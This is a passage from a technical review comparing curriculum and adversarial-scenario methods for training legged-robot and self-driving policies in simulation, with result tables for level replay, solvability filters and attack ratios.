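| Randomisation, easy terrain | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% | 4 |
| Randomisation, mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% | 7 |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% | 13 |
| Level replay, estimated regret | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% | 0 |
| Level replay, learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% | 5 |
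| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% | 11 |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% | 1 |

Plain randomisation did poorly here mainly because its ranges were too hard. On three of the robots, no method solved more than 5% of full-difficulty terrain, so most of its runs probably taught the policy little. Plain randomisation was never among the best methods even on full-difficulty terrain, which was exactly what it had trained on.

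Level replay drew from the same ranges as plain randomisation, so comparing them isolates the effect of selecting levels. Replay by estimated regret raised Go1's success on random terrain from 34.9% to 45.9%. Drawing easier terrain, without measuring the policy's performance, raised it to 61.6%, so on this test changing the range helped more than selecting levels within the original one.

Adapting the terrain to the policy helped more on new types of terrain than on random terrain. The terrain curriculum and the easy version of randomisation performed about equally on random terrain, but on new types the curriculum led by 7 percentage points on Go1 and by more than 14 on Barkour.

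Learnability was no better than estimated regret on random terrain, although it led on new terrain for Barkour. Gilewicz and colleagues used learnability only as a scoring rule within level replay, so they did not test Rutherford's full method, which regularly runs a fresh search. The rankings also depended on the robot. On Spot, all 14 methods were within 3.8 points of one another on random terrain. Policies for Go1 and Barkour were still improving when training ended, so a longer run might change the rankings on those two robots. None of the policies ran on a physical robot.

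### Recorded traffic

Driving researchers have begun to use the same methods. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025) describes a teacher program that represents each traffic scene as a graph and chooses scenes to suit the current policy. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues ran a much larger self-play experiment, with up to 80,000 recorded Waymo scenes, in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026). They compared level replay with drawing every scene equally often. They call this even sampling domain randomisation, but it is natural sampling, because common kinds of scene remain common.

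With 1,000 training scenes, level replay reached a 99% success rate on unseen scenes about a billion steps sooner than natural sampling and took 77% less time. It also learned faster with 10,000 and 80,000 scenes. Natural sampling eventually reached the same success rate, so the clearest benefit was speed. A car succeeded if it reached its destination, even after a collision, because collisions did not end the run.

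Simply favouring the scenes with the most vehicles worked as well as level replay when there were 80,000 scenes, even though this rule ignores how well the policy drives. With 1,000 scenes, it was much slower.

The learnability score also depends on how crowded a scene is, because Koprulu and colleagues calculate p as the share of cars that reach their destinations. If one of two cars fails, the score is 0.25, but if one of 20 fails, it is only 0.0475. As training went on, the score therefore ranked scenes with few cars higher, while the regret estimates ranked crowded ones higher. Even so, learnability was among the best scores at the largest scale.

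Koprulu and colleagues got the best results by spreading replay across many scenes instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring ones. In self-play, each update changes how every car drives, so scores soon go out of date. ADV-0 likewise worked better when its attacker did not always choose the most harmful path. The one advantage of natural sampling was that its policies scored higher on the map-based part of a test of human-like driving.

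These methods would be harder to use with policies that are ready for the road. If a policy fails once in 1,000 runs of a scene, the scene's learnability score is about 0.001, and ten test runs would show no failures 99% of the time. The program would need thousands of runs per scene to distinguish the scene from one where the policy never fails.

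## Adversaries restricted to solvable situations

A designer can also start with an attacker and restrict it so that each attack leaves the car some way to escape. Several driving methods do this, and they differ mainly in how they check whether an escape exists.

### How unsolvable scenes do harm

When every action ends in the same crash penalty, a policy can't learn which action to prefer, but it can still reduce its total penalty by meeting fewer attackers. If it drives slowly and stays well behind other traffic, it makes less progress but avoids some crashes, and it may then drive that way everywhere.

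Training against unsolvable attacks can improve a policy's results in emergency tests while making its everyday driving worse. In *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024) dropped the requirement that their attacker's scenarios be solvable. The policy trained without this requirement collided in 2.1% of dangerous test scenes, compared with 8.8% for the policy trained with it. But in ordinary highway traffic, dropping the requirement raised the collision rate from zero to 1.75%, and the policy made extreme evasive manoeuvres unnecessarily.

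### Attacks that an expert can escape

AlignADV, the method in *From Attacks to Curricula*, uses 480 recorded Waymo scenes, 382 for training and 98 for testing. As in CAT, a traffic model proposes 32 paths for a nearby vehicle. AlignADV adds four steps:

1. **Labelling.** A rule-based expert drives through the scene once for each proposed path. It knows exactly how every other vehicle will move. It brakes if it foresees a collision from the front or side, and speeds up if a vehicle is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85% of its route.
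2. **Tuning.** The path generator trains on pairs of paths, one solvable and one not, with the same preference formula as ADV-0. There the preferred path was the more harmful one, but here it is the solvable one. If the expert fails on all 32 paths, the program prefers those that let it get further.
3. **Prediction.** A network estimates the current policy's chance of success in each scene. Its inputs include the policy's steering and acceleration in 149 standard situations, which the paper calls a behavioural fingerprint. It also receives 20 moments from an earlier policy's drive through the scene, and the current policy's planned action at each.
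4. **Sampling.** The program draws scenes in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the predicted chance of success. The library holds the recorded scenes and up to five attacked versions of each. The program updates p every 25,000 training steps.

Without the filter, the sampling rule would favour impossible scenes, as weighting by failure rate did for Rutherford and colleagues' simulated robots. The learnability score does not favour such scenes, even without a filter.

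The predictor was right about success or failure 73% of the time, rising to 88.5% in the tenth of cases where it was most confident of failure.

### Separating the filter from the sampling

The table shows average results over several random seeds. "CAT" means attacks without the filter.

| Attacks in training | How scenes were drawn | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completed | Crashes, under attack | Route completed |
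|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At random | 18.65% | 73.7% | 40.31% | 65.8% |
| CAT | At random | 15.95% | 75.7% | 35.77% | 67.7% |
| Solvable | At random | 14.79% | 77.8% | 33.27% | 70.1% |
| Solvable | By fixed difficulty | 14.70% | 74.5% | 35.50% | 66.2% |
| Solvable | By past results | 14.85% | 77.1% | 34.97% | 69.2% |
| Solvable | By predicted failure | 11.80% | 79.3% | 31.37% | 71.7% |

In ordinary traffic, the filter lowered the crash rate by 1.2 percentage points, and sampling by predicted failure lowered it by another 3.0. Under attack, the reductions were 2.5 and 1.9 points. These differences are small for a test of 98 scenes, where one scene changes the rate by about a point, and the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 1.1 to 4.4 points. The evidence that the whole method beats training without attacks is more convincing than the evidence for the effect of either part.

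The filter improved route completion more than the sampling did, adding 2.1 points in ordinary traffic and 2.4 under attack. This would be expected if unsolvable attacks make a policy overly cautious. The filter also cut the training steps needed to bring the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16%, from 950,000 to 693,000.

Drawing scenes by a fixed difficulty rating or by the policy's past results was no better overall than drawing them at random. The gain from sampling therefore seems to depend on an up-to-date estimate of what the policy can do. The experiment does not include sampling by predicted failure with unfiltered attacks, which would show how much harm impossible scenes do when the program selects them more often. It also has no policy trained on an even spread of rare cases.

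Surprisingly, the filter matters even though the tuning removed fewer than 4% of the proposed paths. The expert failed on 606 paths before tuning and on 20 afterwards. The reported percentages imply a total of about 15,360 paths, 32 for each of the 480 scenes.

The most likely explanation is that the attacker favours those of the 32 paths with the highest chance of causing a collision, and a path that no car could escape will often rank near the top. The 606 unsolvable paths could all come from as few as 19 scenes, or there could be at least one in every scene. If every scene has one, an attacker might choose an unsolvable path almost every time, even though such paths are rare. The paper doesn't report how many of the chosen attacks were unsolvable, so it is unknown how many attacks the filter affects in practice.

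Tuning may also have changed the attacks in other ways. In the paper's examples, sideswipes from the next lane became tight cut-ins, from which a policy may learn more. The attacks did not become milder by the paper's measure, since the average minimum time to collision stayed at 0.58 seconds, and they remained about as varied.

### A teacher that has to solve its own scenes

AlignADV's expert follows fixed rules, so it never gets better at finding escapes. In asymmetric self-play, the judge of solvability is a policy that learns. Zhang, Biswas and their co-authors, at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, train a teacher and a student together. Each scene runs twice from the same starting point. In one run, the teacher drives some of the vehicles and tries to make the student's vehicles crash. In the other, the teacher drives all of them and has to avoid any collision.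 Its reward is

student's collisions − teacher's collisions + β × realism

where realism measures how closely the vehicles follow recorded driving and β sets its weight. As in PAIRED, the teacher gains nothing overall from a scene that it can't solve itself.

A teacher that drives every vehicle could attack more gently in runs where it also has to escape. To prevent this, the attacking vehicles repeat the same movements in both runs. The teacher also has separate networks for attacking and escaping, and the escaping network has the same design as the student.

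The table compares collision rates for policies trained on different sources of scenes. The dangerous scenes are more than 100 highway events that engineers wrote by hand, including cut-ins, hard braking and cars stopped on the shoulder, and none of these policies trained on them.

| Training | Dangerous scenes | Ordinary highway | City scenes (Argoverse 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 40.4% | 1.88% | 1.02% |
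| Imitation with a collision penalty | 26.7% | 0.37% | 0.33% |
| Recorded scenes where imitation failed | 27.8% | 4.34% | 2.02% |
| Ordinary self-play | 13.7% | 0.99% | 8.12% |
| Attacks from KING, an earlier method | 12.7% | 1.42% | 1.16% |
| Asymmetric self-play | 8.2% | 0.00% | 0.24% |

The teacher's scenes gave the lowest collision rate in all three tests. The third row adapts Bronstein and colleagues' selection of hard segments, but it uses far less data than their 14,000 hours, and the highway set has only about 1,000 recordings to choose from. The poor results in that row are therefore weak evidence of how well selection would work on a large fleet's logs.

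The ordinary self-play row is also a weak test. Zhang and colleagues argue that self-play becomes uneventful as its drivers learn to cooperate. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* argues instead that the traffic keeps changing as the policy learns, and so keeps producing dangerous encounters that are rare in human driving. Gigaflow's results favour the second view, at least when training is very long and driving styles vary.

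The Waabi team then used the trained teacher to create scenes for two planners that work from simulated lidar. One tracks separate objects, and the other estimates which parts of the road are occupied. Unlike the studies of CAT and ADV-0, this experiment included a group of planners trained on the hand-written scenes themselves.

| Training scenes | Goals reached in dangerous scenes, object planner | Goals reached, occupancy planner | Progress on ordinary highway, occupancy planner |
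|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary highway | 40.2% | 31.2% | 460 |
| KING attacks | 83.1% | 38.7% | 467 |
| Teacher's scenes | 92.6% | 64.2% | 300 |
| Hand-written scenes | 80.1% | 64.2% | 297 |

The hand-written scenes had a large advantage because the planners were also tested on them. Even so, the teacher's scenes did better with one planner and equally well with the other. Among driving studies, this one comes closest to comparing an attacker with a list of rare cases, and its result favours the attacker. But the list was short and contained only dangerous highway events, so it fell far short of broad coverage.

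The last column shows that after training on the teacher's scenes, the occupancy planner covered about a third less distance in ordinary traffic. The hand-written scenes had the same effect, while the object planner lost only about 3%. Solvable cases can still make a policy overly cautious, perhaps because a planner that can't assess threats accurately has to slow down for anything that resembles one.

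### Feasibility limits

Training can also teach an attacker to back off before a scene becomes unsolvable. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) estimates the largest feasible region, the set of situations from which some driving policy could still keep a minimum distance from every other vehicle. It learns the region's boundary from drives recorded in CARLA by several driving programs. While the car is inside the region, the attacker receives its usual reward. Once the car leaves or is about to leave, training pushes the attacker to let it stay or return.

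At intersections in one CARLA town, this limit cut the share of runs with a collision from 37.5% to 5%. The paper's measure of infeasible situations fell only from 35.6% to 31.1%, so the limit restrains the attacker but does not keep every scene solvable. Chen and colleagues report that the boundary shifts with the training settings because they had too little data. They built FREA to test cars and did not train a driving policy on its scenes.

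Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, object that a boundary of this kind depends on particular driving programs, and may rule out situations that a better driver could escape. They calculate physical limits instead. For two vehicles approaching head-on, the shortest distance in which both can stop is

v₁²/(2a₁) + v₂²/(2a₂)

where v is speed and a is the hardest possible braking. At 15 metres per second and 7.5 metres per second squared each, that comes to 30 metres. If the gap is smaller, braking can't prevent a crash, and the program checks whether the car could move aside in time. The attacker then looks for scenes that are physically escapable but that the current policy is likely to fail.

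Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned a simple policy on these scenes, separately for each of eight traffic situations, and tested it on routes it had not trained on. Its crash rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. Training on scenes from ChatScene, which turns written descriptions into simulated traffic, reduced it to 13.4%. Most of the difference between the two methods came from lane changes and left turns, though ChatScene's scenes worked better for obstacles in the road. The policy received only four numbers as input, one of which recorded whether a vehicle was ahead. The fine-tuning test included no ordinary traffic, so it could not detect whether the policy had become too timid.

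### How often to attack

Even solvable attacks take training time away from ordinary driving. *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the balance between the two. A vision-language model edits the path of a nearby vehicle in CARLA to create a hazard, such as sudden braking. A later step makes the path physically drivable but does not check whether the car being trained can avoid the hazard. The table shows average crash rates over three seeds.

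| Ordinary scenes per attack | Attacks as a share of training | Crashes, under attack | Crashes, ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | 20% | 27% | 20% |
| 8 | 11% | 30% | 23% |
| 16 | 6% | 30% | 17% |

The paper recommends one attack for every eight ordinary scenes, partly because that ratio gave the fewest collisions per kilometre under attack. But the last three rows are too close to rank with so few seeds. It is clearer that using attacks in a third of training did worse than using them in a fifth or less, even in tests that consisted of attacks. Shi and colleagues likewise used attacks in only about 5% of their walking robot's fine-tuning.

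AlignADV uses far more attacks. The probability that it generates a new attack at the start of a run rises from zero to 90% by the middle of training. Its attacks are nearly all solvable and are introduced gradually, either of which might allow a larger share, but nobody has varied the share and the filter in the same experiment. SAGE also introduces its attacks gradually. Nie and colleagues found that, in recorded traffic, the SAGE-trained policy completed 77% of its route, against 67% for the CAT-trained one, and drove faster, with a similar collision rate.

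Even a small share of adversarial examples can disturb ordinary driving for a while. In *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), about 10% of a driving planner's training examples came from attacks. At the start, the planner made no uncomfortable manoeuvres in ordinary scenes. After two of the eight rounds of training, it made them in 23% of a small validation set, but the problem was gone by the end.

Mixing also helps when a planner predicts what others will do. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) tested a planner on jaywalking pedestrians and found that the planner did better when it weighed ordinary and hostile predictions together than when it used either kind alone.

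### What counts as an escape

Each of these methods needs a test of whether a situation is solvable, and the test's limits affect what the policy can learn. AlignADV's expert brakes or accelerates but stays in its lane, so attacks that can be escaped only by swerving are labeled unsolvable. The requirement to complete 85% of the route also excludes scenes where the right response is to stop and wait, as Waymo's cars should have done at flooded roads.

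In other cases, the same expert can be too generous, passing scenes that no real driver could handle, because it knows every vehicle's future path. For example, it can brake for a cut-in before the other car has begun to turn. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a scene is valid only if the car can escape without reacting during the first 0.6 seconds of the attack.

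A solvable attack can also be too easy. When Zeng and colleagues had the car in front brake, half of the valid scenes required only very gentle braking from the car behind, at 0.5 m/s² or less. When they required more dangerous attacks, up to a set limit, the median required braking rose to 2 m/s², but the number of valid scenes from 100 attempts fell from 73 to 64.

When a planner learns by imitation, whatever judges a scenario solvable usually also supplies the example response, and a poor example can keep the planner from learning from a good adversarial scenario. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, braking in the example response was capped at 4 metres per second squared for comfort. This was too weak when the vehicle in front braked at more than twice that rate, and the planner kept failing in those scenes. Zeng and colleagues found that the gain from fine-tuning depended on the following distance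 in the example response, not on which program generated the adversarial scenario.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared attacks aimed at a planner's own weaknesses with untargeted ones. The untargeted scenes improved one planner but not the other, while the targeted scenes gave the best results for both. However, the example response in the untargeted scenes was the recorded path, which didn't react to the attack, so the comparison can't separate the effect of targeting from that of better example responses.

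None of these filters adds a new kind of hazard. AlignADV's library holds at most 1,910 attacks at a time, each made by changing one vehicle's path in one of 382 recorded scenes. The Waabi teacher also starts from recorded scenes, and its realism term keeps the scenes it produces close to them.

Zeng and colleagues give some idea of what this leaves out. They started from the US road-safety regulator's list of 37 pre-crash situations and had a language model write specifications for the 16 that their data could represent. The program produced valid scenes for 11 of these, which account for about 47% of crashes. Some of the others needed a reversing vehicle or the state of a traffic light, which the data or the software did not provide. Another 14 were outside the method's scope because they involve a single vehicle, an object, an animal or an evasive manoeuvre.
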